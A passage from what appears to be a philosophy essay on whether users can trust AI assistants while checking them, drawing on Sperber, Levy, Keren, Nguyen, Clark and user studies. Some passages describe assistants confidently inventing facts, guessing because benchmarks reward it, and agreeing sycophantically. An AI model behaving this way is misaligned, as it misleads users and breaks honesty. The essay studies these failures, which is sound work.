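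Mercier may well be right that people are hard to talk out of their beliefs. But an applicant who asks an AI for a deadline has no prior belief about the date, so even someone who is hard to persuade about politics can accept a wrong answer.

### Why speakers might be honest anyway

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replies that Michaelian overlooks how vigilance affects speakers. As Grodniewicz explains it, hearers needn't catch most lies when they hear them. Some people catch some lies, often later, and liars who are caught suffer for it. In Sperber's words, "falsehoods may be disbelieved, and dishonesty may have reputational costs". Speakers therefore lie less often, and hearers may never encounter lies they would have missed.

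Grodniewicz supports this with an analysis by Johannes Abeler and colleagues of 429 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number. They could lie without anyone knowing, but on average gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues found that the results fitted a combination of wanting to be honest and wanting to appear honest. Sperber's account would predict the wish to appear honest, but the experiments don't show that vigilance produced it.

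Michaelian argues that people are honest mainly because telling the truth is easier than lying. A liar has to invent something coherent, suppress the truth and watch how the audience responds, and may feel guilty. Michaelian also includes punishment by others among the drawbacks of lying, so the disagreement with Sperber is partly about emphasis.

If speakers are mostly honest, an individual hearer may not need to monitor them. Herbert compares this to drawing from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. A person who inspects every marble will reliably get red ones, but so will someone wearing a blindfold. Herbert argues that the honesty of most speakers likewise makes believing them reliable without monitoring, so reliability can't be the reason that knowledge requires monitoring. Sperber could accept this for one hearer but not for all hearers, because speakers would have less reason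 to be honest if nobody monitored them.

How far this reassures an AI user depends on how many of the AI's answers are true, which the user often doesn't know. Accepting answers without checking them may also be reliable enough to give the user knowledge but still too risky for a scholarship application.

### When the source has no reputation at stake

If a friend gives the applicant the wrong deadline and the applicant finds out, the friend will probably be embarrassed and take more care next time, and mutual acquaintances may hear about the mistake. If an AI assistant gives the wrong deadline, the applicant may be furious, but the assistant has no standing with the applicant to lose, and it will answer the next person who asks in much the same way.

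Michaelian discusses the idea that punishment would keep speakers honest if hearers could verify statements fairly easily and speakers were penalized when a falsehood was discovered. A scholarship deadline is easy to verify, but nothing in the conversation penalizes the model for getting it wrong. The mental effort of lying doesn't keep models accurate either, since a model can produce an invented date as easily as a real one.

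The company that makes the assistant does have a reputation, so part of Sperber's mechanism still applies. Tests such as AA-Omniscience catch many wrong answers, and the published error rates may influence which assistant people choose. Testers and other users are then vigilant on the applicant's behalf, much as other people's vigilance makes a stranger more likely to be honest. But this pressure, like legal liability, affects a company's overall record more than the answer about any one deadline, and benchmarks that reward guessing give companies a reason to build assistants that guess.

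Another problem with relying on other people's vigilance is that Sperber's mechanism deters only falsehoods that somebody eventually notices. If a company corrects the errors that users complain about, it will likely fix the obvious ones first, and those that remain may be harder to spot. An applicant who benefits from other users' complaints could therefore face fewer errors but be less able to catch them.

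### How much checking each account requires

We can compare the accounts using two mistakes by the assistant. In the first, the assistant gives last year's deadline of 15 January, but the applicant has received an email saying that the deadlines have changed. In the second, the assistant says the essay can be 1,000 words long when the limit is 800, and nothing the applicant knows or sees suggests that the answer is wrong. The table lists five possible requirements, from weakest to strongest.

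| Requirement | Who supports it | Old deadline, with an email | Wrong word limit, with no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to notice defeaters | Goldberg and Henderson | Doubted if the email comes to mind | Missed |
| Continuous low-level monitoring | Fricker, as a duty; Sperber and colleagues, as a description | More likely to be doubted | Missed |
| An explicit check when a sign appears | Michaelian and Levine, as a description | Corrected, if the applicant notices the conflict | Missed |
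| Explicit checks on a schedule | None of these authors | Corrected if the schedule covers deadlines | Corrected only if it covers word limits |
| A check of every claim | None of these authors | Corrected | Corrected |

The two weakest requirements are hard to separate in practice. Goldberg suggests that the disposition may consist of a constant unconscious check for coherence, which would make it a form of monitoring. The difference is clearer when an applicant would respond to the email if they remembered it, but reading the answer doesn't remind them of it. Meeting either requirement can lead the applicant to doubt 15 January, but they have to open the scholarship page to find the correct date.

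All of these authors treat an explicit check as a natural next step after a warning sign. Fricker expects hearers to respond appropriately to the signs they register, and Sperber and colleagues think that a conflict between beliefs triggers a more deliberate assessment. They differ from Michaelian over whether monitoring was already running when the sign appeared. That difference matters to a theory of the mind, but not to the applicant with the wrong word limit, who has no sign to respond to in either case.

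None of these accounts requires checking every claim. Fricker explicitly rejects extensive vetting, and Locke, who denied that other people's opinions could give us knowledge, comes closest to wanting it. Even the assistant's short answer about the scholarship contained a date, a time, a time zone and a rule about referees, so checking every claim in it would mean looking up the whole answer again.

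Scheduled checks, such as opening the official page for every deadline, take much less effort. They matter less in theories about human speakers, because other people's vigilance and the consequences of lying already keep most testimony honest. These pressures protect users of an AI assistant less well, so those users have more reason to check on a schedule.

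## Whether a person can trust and check at the same time

If an applicant checks every scholarship deadline from an AI assistant against the official page, some philosophers would say she doesn't trust the assistant, even if she claims to. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, calls "trust but verify" oxymoronic, because people who trust someone don't take precautions against being let down. Another argument, from the philosophy of mind, is that a tool becomes part of someone's thinking only when they stop noticing it, but gaining knowledge from a tool seems to require attention to how reliable it is. If either argument is sound, users may have to choose between using an assistant easily and using it responsibly.

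### Why precautions seem to destroy trust

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting people goes beyond relying on them. Nguyen illustrates the difference with a lecturer who starts using a colleague's daily walk past the office at five to twelve as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't come one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer would feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal to be a sign of real trust. She also thought trust is a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand.

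Levy's version of the problem runs roughly as follows.

1. Trusting someone exposes a person to serious harm, including betrayal.
2. It is rational to take precautions against serious harm.
3. Someone who takes precautions against a person doesn't fully trust that person.
4. Trust therefore gives people a good reason to do something that would destroy it.

The third premise makes checking a problem. Levy supports it with the example of a parent who tells a friend she is trusted to look after the children, then installs security cameras. The friend could fairly protest that the parent doesn't trust her at all. Levy thinks a parent who quietly makes other plans in case the friend lets them down doesn't trust her either.

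Keren's *Trust and Belief* gives a similar example. Before going out on an errand, a shop owner turns on the security camera because she is leaving an employee alone with a lot of money in the till. She may sincerely believe that he is honest and want the camera only as a precaution. Keren holds that she still doesn't trust him not to steal. Someone can take any number of precautions against a belief being false and still hold it, but taking such precautions is incompatible with trust, so trusting people must involve more than believing they are trustworthy.

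Keren suggests that the extra element is a preemptive reason, an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz that means a reason not to act on certain other reasons. An order to halt, for example, gives a soldier a reason to stop and also a reason not to weigh up whether stopping is wise. Similarly, trusting someone gives us a reason not to act on considerations that would otherwise favour precautions. When we learn something from a speaker, the main precaution we can take is to weigh other evidence, so trusting the speaker means not doing that. In a later chapter, Keren makes the stronger claim that trusting a speaker means relying solely on the speaker's word.

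Suppose Sandy says "take my word for it", and we do. She can't complain that we should have considered all the evidence before believing her, because she asked us not to. Evelyn can make that complaint if she only offered us a piece of good evidence. An applicant who compares the assistant's date with the scholarship page treats the assistant like Evelyn. In Keren's terms, the applicant relies on the assistant, perhaps heavily, but doesn't trust it about this date.

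Keren's account also explains what makes a second opinion useful. Two doctors can rely on each other's diagnosis if each has examined the patient first. But they can't both believe the diagnosis merely because the other does, since neither would have any evidence about the patient. Likewise, an applicant who checks an assistant's answer about a deadline against a forum post gets no further evidence that the date is right if its writer got the date from the same assistant.

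### Monitoring that leaves trust alone

On Levy's account, trust need not be blind. Like Sperber and colleagues, Levy infers that people must have some protection against deceit, because trust has survived. Levy also takes up Fricker's view that people monitor speakers unconsciously, and adds that they start to scrutinise a speaker deliberately only when this monitoring raises an alarm. Unlike deliberate scrutiny, unconscious monitoring doesn't undermine trust.

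The babysitter would have no reason to object to this kind of monitoring. A parent who never thinks about whether the babysitter is reliable would still notice if the children became frightened of her. The parent can respond if something goes wrong, but hasn't taken precautions or planned for the babysitter to fail.

*Caveat Usor*, a short paper on trust in AI, applies this answer to machines by combining it with Nguyen's account. It describes vigilance toward an AI system as a disposition to suspend one's unquestioning attitude temporarily when signs of malfunction appear. Actively searching for such signs would be incompatible with trust. The paper recommends this disposition toward every AI system, however well designed, because any judgement that something is trustworthy can turn out to be wrong.

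This answer permits less checking than users of AI may need. Under it, an applicant can open the scholarship page after noticing something odd. But opening the page for every deadline, whether or not anything seems wrong, is a deliberate precaution of the kind that Levy and Keren think trust excludes, even though such checks catch errors that show no sign.

### Whether suspicion grows out of control

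Levy thinks that trying to become slightly more suspicious without giving up trust seldom works, and uses a Twitter hoax to explain why. In July 2020 the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced on Twitter that the anonymous anthropology professor behind the account @sciencing_bi had died of COVID-19. McLaughlin had invented the professor. "We should have known", said the geneticist Michael Eisen, and people who had been fooled soon listed the signs they had missed. @sciencing_bi had used stock photos and collected donations through McLaughlin's payment account, and each Twitter account had sometimes answered questions addressed to the other.

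Levy disagrees with Eisen. A real professor hiding from her employer might well have used stock photos and asked a friend to handle donations. These details look like evidence of fraud only to someone who already suspects it. Levy thinks most evidence about whether people are trustworthy is ambiguous, so how we interpret it depends heavily on whether we start from trust or suspicion. Someone who decides to be a little more careful starts looking for bad signs, finds them easily because ordinary behaviour is full of them, and becomes more suspicious with each one. Even a friendly remark seems manipulative. So trying to trust slightly less tends to end in outright distrust.

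Levy argues that greater suspicion would do people more harm than good, because most speakers are honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 accounts are fake, and a more suspicious reader rejects 80 percent of the fakes but also 10 percent of the genuine accounts. The reader avoids 8 impostors but loses 99 honest informants. Levy adds that suspicion in cases like this one, where the impostor claimed to be of Hopi descent, would most hurt members of disadvantaged groups, who already tend to be believed less than they should be.

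Deliberately sharpening the implicit processes may not avoid the problem. A reviewer of scientific papers could read Retraction Watch, a website about withdrawn research, every day. This would probably make the reviewer more sensitive to signs of fraud, but Levy expects it would also make them consciously look for fraud in every paper.

Levy presents no experiment showing that small increases in suspicion escalate, and relies mainly on the ambiguity of the evidence and on confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a view one already holds. Both apply when people judge each other's motives, but they apply much less well to a scholarship deadline, because the official page either gives the same date as the assistant or it doesn't. An applicant who finds that the dates match may well trust the assistant more afterwards. Suspicion seems more likely to escalate if the applicant studies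 the wording of an answer for hints of error, since almost any phrase can look evasive to a suspicious reader.

### A source that cannot be insulted

Checking a person can do harm even if the check finds nothing wrong. The babysitter may be hurt by the cameras. Levy also notes that most people respond well to being trusted, so a parent who visibly distrusts the babysitter may lose some of the goodwill that made her a good choice. An AI assistant won't be offended if the applicant opens the scholarship page, and doing so won't make its next answer worse.

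In Levy's view, whether someone trusts or merely relies depends on how they would feel if let down. Aisha's car has always started, but she is only relying on it if she would feel disappointed, not betrayed, when it failed one morning. Likewise, an applicant who would only be disappointed by a wrong date is relying on the assistant rather than trusting it, so they can check its answers as much as they like without destroying any trust.

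Nguyen's account makes this escape harder, since it allows people to trust objects. After a head-on collision caused by another driver, Nguyen still relied on other drivers and judged their goodwill as before, but could no longer drive without worrying about them. Nguyen had lost a settled state of mind, which people can also have or lose toward a rope or the ground. Nguyen thinks people can even feel betrayed by an object, much as they can by their own failing memory, because they had let the object become part of how they think and act. If checking an assistant unsettles the user in this way, it could destroy trust without insulting anyone.

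However, the attitude Nguyen calls "unquestioning" allows some questioning. It consists of two dispositions, one to accept immediately that a thing will do its job and another to deflect questions about whether it will. A person can make exceptions and still have both dispositions. For example, Nguyen might discover that a friend who knows a lot about films is probably wrong about the cast of one, question that claim, and go on accepting the friend's other claims about films. Likewise, an applicant can check one surprising date and go on trusting the assistant.

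People can also question a source in general while trusting its particular claims. Nguyen's example is Esi, a psychologist who studies how unreliable memory is and admits that hers is unreliable too. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question what she remembers about breakfast or her next medical appointment. By the same standard, a user may know an assistant's published error rate and still trust it. Awareness of possible error needn't destroy trust, but it can also be useless, since Esi will still miss an appointment she misremembers if she never checks her diary.

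An applicant who checks every date before using it is a harder case. Nguyen defines trusting a source about a subject as having an attitude of not questioning its claims about that subject. By this definition, the applicant doesn't trust the assistant about dates but may trust it completely about grammar. There is no obvious drawback to this. Much of the apparent conflict between trusting and checking disappears if people trust a source about some subjects and check it about others, as most of us do with our friends.

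A person may also be able to trust and check the same date. Suppose the applicant puts the assistant's date straight into a calendar without doubting it, then routinely compares every new date with its official source on Sunday evening. Keren would presumably count this routine as a precaution, and so as a sign that trust is incomplete. Nguyen's account is less clear. Nguyen writes that trust lowers the barrier of "monitoring, challenging, checking, and questioning", which suggests that trust excludes the Sunday routine. But Nguyen defines trust as a disposition against deliberating about whether the source will be right, and someone following a routine needn't deliberate about that. Surveys in which the same people report both trusting AI and checking it fit the reading that allows routine checks.

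Nguyen also distinguishes trust from whatever led to it, so a climber can inspect a rope beforehand and still trust it during the climb. The inspection supports that trust because a sound rope will still be sound an hour later. An assistant giving one correct deadline is weaker evidence about its next answer, which may concern a subject on which the assistant is much less reliable. Users therefore can't expect a single check to justify a long period of unquestioning use.

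### Clark's dilemma about tools

The argument about tools starts from the extended-mind thesis. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that the physical machinery of a person's mind can include things outside the body. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to know where a museum is, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, so it can be part of his mind. Many philosophers reject this conclusion.

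Otto's notebook is comparable to memory only if he accepts what he reads in it automatically. People don't usually inspect their memory and decide whether to believe it. They remember an address and set off. Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, recognised that this automatic acceptance makes it hard to also say that Otto knows the address. The problem arises in four steps.

1. A tool is part of a person's mind only if they use it automatically, without treating it as an object to examine.
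2. A person gains knowledge through a tool only if they take care that it is reliable.
3. Taking care that a tool is reliable means treating it as an object to examine.
4. A tool therefore can't be part of a person's mind and give them knowledge at the same time.

People who think the mind is confined to the head face a milder version of the same difficulty. Levy points out that people often can't use an external resource both smoothly and responsibly, whether or not it counts as part of the mind. An applicant who asks an assistant thirty questions while writing an essay benefits mainly from being able to write without stopping, and each check interrupts the writing.

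### How much care knowledge requires

The second step of the dilemma isn't obvious. According to reliabilism, a belief counts as knowledge if it is true and comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, if Otto's notebook is accurate, he can gain knowledge from it without taking any care.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard objects with the case of Temp, who forms beliefs about the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper constantly adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, but Pritchard thinks Temp doesn't know the temperature, because the helper makes the beliefs true and Temp's own ability plays no part. Clark compares this to admiring a darts player who keeps hitting the bull's-eye, then learning that the darts steer themselves.

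Pritchard therefore requires that knowledge come from a reliable process that is properly integrated with the rest of a person's thinking, so that the person deserves a significant share of the credit for their true belief. This requirement can be easy to meet. In another of his examples, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town, asks the first person she meets for directions and gets the right answer. She knows the way, because she wouldn't have asked an obvious tourist or believed an obviously false answer.

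But the demand becomes stricter when Pritchard applies it to Otto. Pritchard stresses that Otto realised his memory was failing and deliberately adopted the notebook to compensate. Clark replies that he and Chalmers left this detail out on purpose, since it turns the notebook into something Otto thinks about. Pritchard doesn't require the same reflection for eyesight. A child can learn about a room by looking at it, without any idea of why eyes are reliable. But Pritchard at first says that someone who acquires a new device later in life should form a view of how reliable it is. Clark doubts this and borrows an example from Fred Adams. People given replacement lenses for cataracts may trust what they see as soon as the lenses are fitted, even if they know nothing about optics.

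Pritchard then relaxes the requirement. A new device may be integrated well enough if the person would respond when its results conflicted with their other information. Orestis Palermos builds an account on this idea, in which a person's abilities need only be connected so that the person would notice and respond if one of them went wrong. As long as nothing seems wrong, the person can carry on without questioning millions of beliefs one by one. Clark calls this "a kind of background monitoring".

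Palermos's requirement resembles Goldberg's condition that a hearer be sensitive to reasons for doubt, and both are hard to meet when an error is plausible. An applicant may meet Palermos's requirement when an AI gives a deadline that falls before applications open, but is unlikely to meet it when the AI gives a plausible wrong date.

### A thermometer user who never notices

Clark thinks that even Palermos requires too much awareness, because the person must be able to become conscious that a source is unreliable in certain circumstances. To show how a person might do without this ability, he changes the thermometer story. The hidden helper now takes every Wednesday off. Temp notices that projects relying on the thermometer go wrong on Wednesdays, and consciously decides to ignore it on that day.

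A second user, Temp2, never notices the pattern. She sees the word "Wednesday" on her computer each Wednesday morning, and her brain gradually associates it with bad readings. On Wednesdays she may still look at the thermometer, but the reading doesn't register or affect what she does. If the helper started taking Tuesdays off instead, the association would slowly change. Temp2 has never doubted the thermometer or even thought about whether to use it, yet she relies on it only when it is right. Clark considers this a real form of care about the truth, though an unconscious one.

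If Clark is right, the dilemma fails at its third step, because a person can take care that a tool is reliable without examining it. Otto's brain could give less weight to information from the notebook whenever that information had tended to be wrong, as it might with a vague memory. Otto would notice only that some entries didn't convince him.

Temp2 is imaginary, so her case shows only that such learning is conceivable. To argue that it is also plausible, Clark cites research on unconscious learning, including studies of implicit bias, in which people form associations about social groups without being aware of it. But these associations are often unfair or false, so the same research suggests that unconscious learning can make people worse judges of a source as well as better ones.

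### Weighting a source by its precision

Clark's explanation of Temp2 comes from predictive processing, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its predictions when the input differs. Sometimes expectation overrides the input. For example, the hollow back of a face mask looks like a normal face with the nose sticking out, because people have seen countless faces and hardly any hollow ones. At other times the input should override expectation, so the brain needs a way to weight each. According to the theory, it estimates how precise each source is in the circumstances, and gives vision less weight in fog than in sunshine.

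Precision here has an exact meaning. It is the inverse of the variance, or one divided by the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely a source's errors spread. If two sources make independent errors and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision:

combined estimate = (own estimate × own precision + tool reading × tool precision) ÷ (own precision + tool precision)

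Suppose Temp2 would guess that a room is at 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 4, and the thermometer reads 26, with a standard deviation of 2. Her precision (1 divided by the variance) is 1/16 and the thermometer's is 1/4, so the thermometer gets four times as much weight. The combined estimate is (20 × 1 + 26 × 4) ÷ 5, or 24.8 degrees. If the thermometer's standard deviation is 8 on another day, its precision falls to 1/64 and her guess gets four times as much weight as the reading. The combined estimate is then 21.2 degrees, so the same reading of 26 moves her estimate by 1.2 degrees instead of 4.8.

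In this precise sense, people could check a source without thinking about it, but the method has two weaknesses. First, it helps only people who have a reasonable estimate of their own. If Temp2 had almost no idea of the temperature, and her guess had a standard deviation of 20, even the bad thermometer would move her from 20 to about 25.2 degrees. An applicant with no idea when the deadline is has little choice but to follow the assistant or look elsewhere. Second, the applicant can't compromise between 8 and 15 January, since only one of them is the deadline.

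The weights must also be right. Suppose the thermometer's standard deviation is really 8, but Temp2's brain treats it as 2. Her combined estimates will then have a standard deviation of about 6.4, so she would do better to use only her own guesses, which have a standard deviation of 4. She will also be far too confident, because her brain will put the standard deviation of the combined estimates at only about 1.8. A repeated error is particularly misleading, because a user could easily take consistency for accuracy. For example, an assistant that always retrieves last year's page will give the same date every time.

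### Tools that should become noticeable again

In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2018) questions whether people should want smart tools to disappear from their attention. The idea goes back to Martin Heidegger, who observed that a skilled carpenter thinks about the work and hardly notices the hammer unless it breaks. Maurice Merleau-Ponty said something similar of a blind person who senses the street through a cane. Many computer interface designers have since made this invisibility a goal. Wheeler doesn't object to the goal for doorknobs, but thinks it is dangerous when a tool classifies things or helps people decide what to do.

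Wheeler's example is a 2013 experiment in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs of cars so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. An image-recognition system that had correctly identified the cars no longer classified the altered pictures as cars. Wheeler concludes that such systems may classify things differently from their users. Users who no longer notice the system may adopt its classifications without realising it, including classifications of other people. If the extended-mind thesis is true, these could even count as the users' own unconscious beliefs, for which others might hold them responsible.

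Wheeler therefore wants some smart tools to attract attention without interrupting what people are doing. He compares these tools to music that people listen to, and the ones he fears to the background recordings that the Muzak company piped into workplaces to keep employees productive. Spoken directions from a map application are a practical model, because a driver can hear the instruction to turn left and reject it if the road is closed, without stopping driving. Wheeler accepts that a tool of this kind may not be part of the driver's mind, and thinks the trade-off is worthwhile.

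Clark could agree with much of this. He says that conscious scrutiny lets people do things that unconscious weighting can't, such as teaching each other how to test a source. When a calculator gives a result far from his own rough estimate, he can ask whether the calculator is faulty or he pressed the wrong key. He denies only that a tool must receive such scrutiny before it can be part of someone's mind. That is compatible with Wheeler's advice, which is about the kinds of tool people should monitor.

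Chatbots complicate Wheeler's proposal. He expected people to be more likely to notice a device if they talked to it, because it would seem to be another intelligence. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024) argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that a chatbot can be noticeable in this way and still escape scrutiny. Users may experience it as a "quasi-other", a little like a person, while the text box and the easily understood prose fade from attention. Both the apparent personality and the flow of the conversation encourage trust. On this view, users need to notice that the chatbot could be wrong, and talking to it doesn't make them notice that.

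The flow may break when a user recognises a false or strange answer. This makes the chatbot noticeable mainly to the users who least needed its answer. Heersmink and colleagues describe asking ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa and getting the answer 1815. Someone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 will stop and start wondering about the chatbot's other answers too, but someone who doesn't know may read on.

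Heersmink and colleagues base their analysis on their own conversations with early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and didn't test how other people react. By July 2023 ChatGPT was answering 1502, and a current assistant is very unlikely to make such a mistake with a famous painting. But a lower error rate doesn't change who notices the remaining errors. Heersmink and colleagues recommend that chatbots cite sources and indicate how confident they are, and they admit that reminding users of a chatbot's limits will make conversations less smooth. Source links are now common and make checking easier, but an applicant can still read past a link without opening it, just as they can read past a wrong date.

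### What unconscious monitoring has to learn from

Levy and Clark start from quite different problems and reach nearly the same solution. A person can be ready to respond to error without thinking about it, so using a source without doubt isn't the same as using it blindly. People therefore don't have to choose between constant scrutiny and no protection. This solution leaves open whether the monitoring works well, but both philosophers assume that experience will make it do so. Levy says that feedback calibrates implicit vigilance, and that people become more vigilant as fraud becomes more common. Clark's Temp2 learns to ignore the thermometer because her projects fail on Wednesdays.

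Her failures are obvious and soon follow the bad readings, and a visible cue, the word "Wednesday", distinguishes the bad readings from the good ones. Users of AI often have none of these advantages. Suppose the assistant gives the deadline as 15 January when it is 8 January. An applicant who submits on the 10th may learn of the mistake weeks later, from a rejection that gives no reason. An applicant who submits on the 5th will never learn of it, and will remember the assistant as helpful.

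Undiscovered errors of this kind count as successes in the user's experience. Suppose 10 of an assistant's last 100 answers were wrong, and the user found out about 2 of them. The assistant would then seem to be wrong 2 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent. The user's unconscious weighting could work perfectly and still give the assistant too much weight, as Temp2 did when her brain treated a standard deviation of 8 as 2. The errors the user discovers are also likely to be the obvious ones, so the user will learn little about how to recognise the others.

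Some workplaces supply the missing feedback artificially. Clark mentions airport security scanners that occasionally show operators a false image of a suspicious object. Real threats are so rare that an operator's attention would otherwise lapse. The false images also let supervisors see whether the operator is still alert.

Ordinary users have no such system, but they can get similar feedback by checking some answers that look fine. Suppose the same user had picked 20 of the 100 answers at random and looked them up. On average, they would have found 2 errors, as many as they found by accident, but 2 errors out of 20 would give the correct error rate of 10 percent. An estimate from so small a sample could easily be inaccurate, however. Levy's account of trust between people discourages explicit checks without a warning sign, but for users of AI such checks may be the best way to keep unconscious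 monitoring accurate.

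## Whether ordinary warning signs work on AI text

Background monitoring depends on signs of error, and people learn many of those signs from dealing with each other. A friend who says "mid-January, I think" is probably guessing, but an AI assistant may state an invented date with no sign of doubt.

### Why style is evidence about people

A feature of an answer is evidence of error only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Hesitation and vagueness meet this condition in people because it is hard to be fluent and specific without knowledge. Few people can speak fluently about complicated rules they haven't read, and someone who invents details has to do it quickly and keep them consistent. Anyone can sound confident at first, but a friend who was certain of the wrong date will be less credible next time. Apparent disinterest also makes a person more credible, since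 someone with nothing to sell has less reason to mislead.

These deterrents hardly apply to a language model, which has no reputation with the applicant to protect and can add another detail in a few words. It has no personal stake in the answer, but it can still make mistakes. If nearly all of an assistant's answers are fluent, confident and detailed, readers can't use those qualities to tell which answers are right.

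### Honest non-signals and broken cues

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls qualities such as fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals". They are honest because the assistant really has them, and non-signals because they don't indicate what they would in a person.

1. People judge speakers partly by fluency, warmth, apparent competence and lack of self-interest.
2. These qualities are informative in people because they usually take knowledge, effort or some risk.
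3. A language model can produce them at almost no cost, whether or not its answer is right.
4. People respond to them much as they would if a person had written the text.
5. AI text may therefore fail to make people vigilant, even when it is wrong and nobody intends to deceive them.

People have learned to ignore some signals that take little effort to produce, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. Maynard thinks people don't discount AI answers in the same way because the prose looks as if it took effort, fits the user's question, and has no obvious sales pitch. People may still learn to discount fluent AI text, as they did with advertising. Maynard accepts this possibility, and expects knowledge of the subject, comparison with other sources and clear feedback about errors to protect users.

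The third step mostly describes how models work, though Maynard overstates it by saying that models don't naturally signal the limits of their knowledge. Some leading models now do signal those limits by declining most of the questions they can't answer correctly. The fourth step is the doubtful one. Maynard describes the whole account as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more and trust their own ability to catch its errors.

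Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, attributes the problem to the signs rather than to readers. On this account, readers still compare claims with their own beliefs, as Sperber and colleagues describe. But developers train models toward answers that people like, and people like confident, well-organised prose. The models therefore sound as confident as a human speaker, but without the reputation and interests that constrain a human speaker's confidence. Kubsch writes that "the machinery is intact and its cue ecology is broken", so Mercier's evidence that people are hard to fool may not carry over to AI.

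Kubsch adds that readers who can't judge a claim's content may invent a speaker and judge that speaker instead. For example, someone who thinks of science as technical and settled may read dense jargon and imagine an expert, while someone whose community has been harmed by science may imagine a person to distrust.

Kubsch cites experiments in which readers slowed down at statements that contradicted their knowledge, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. Maynard cites evidence that people judge statements truer when they are easy to process, sometimes even when they know better, and that warnings don't remove the effect. Those findings concern reading in general, and it remains a hypothesis that AI text lowers vigilance more than equally fluent human text does. Kubsch also says that nobody has measured whether readers who notice a conflict act on it when an AI sounds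 sure. This is hard to test because asking people to evaluate an answer prompts a check they might otherwise have skipped.

### Hits, false alarms and discriminability

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can measure how well a user tells wrong answers from right ones. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the user doubts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the user doubts.

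Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A user doubts 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, for a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, this user's d′ is about 1.28. A user who doubts right answers as often as wrong ones has a d′ of zero, however many answers they doubt.

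A more suspicious user with the same d′ might doubt 16 of the 20 wrong answers, but would also doubt roughly 26 of the 80 right ones. Telling people to be more sceptical may therefore change only how often they doubt answers. To raise d′, they need better signs or more knowledge.

### How well users judge AI answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge AI answers from the text alone. Their 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't ordinarily see. They calculated this confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible responses.

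The researchers scored participants' ratings and the models' internal confidence by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. With ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. On standard assumptions, this is a d′ of roughly 0.3 for the participants and 1 for the models. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of that information did not reach participants.

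Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models often got wrong. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants went along with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Doubting the model did little to help participants because they had no better answer to replace its answer with.

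In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations from a bare statement of about nine words to, for one model, a median of 115 words. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination scores were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Participants did respond to wording such as "I am not sure", so people can use expressions of doubt when a model provides them.

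The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their stated confidence can still mislead. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models expressed more confidence in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's, and that their confidence in their "own" answers matched accuracy less well. An applicant who asks an assistant whether it is sure about 15 January is therefore getting an assessment biased towards the answer it already gave.

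A small experiment suggests that the effect of length isn't simple. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the answers. The table shows the study's estimated rates and the d′ calculated from them.

| Length of answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
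|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.3 |

Participants couldn't tell wrong short answers from right ones at all, and did best with medium-length ones. But each answer responded to a different question, so the questions may explain some of the difference. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 36 to 71 percent for the hit rate on medium-length answers. The experiment is better evidence that people miss many errors than that a particular length helps people spot them.

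### When the assistant agrees

Agreement is normally a good sign. If the applicant believes the deadline is 15 January and a friend looks it up and says the same, the date is more likely to be right. The friend's agreement would be much weaker evidence if they tended to agree with everything. AI models often have this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy.

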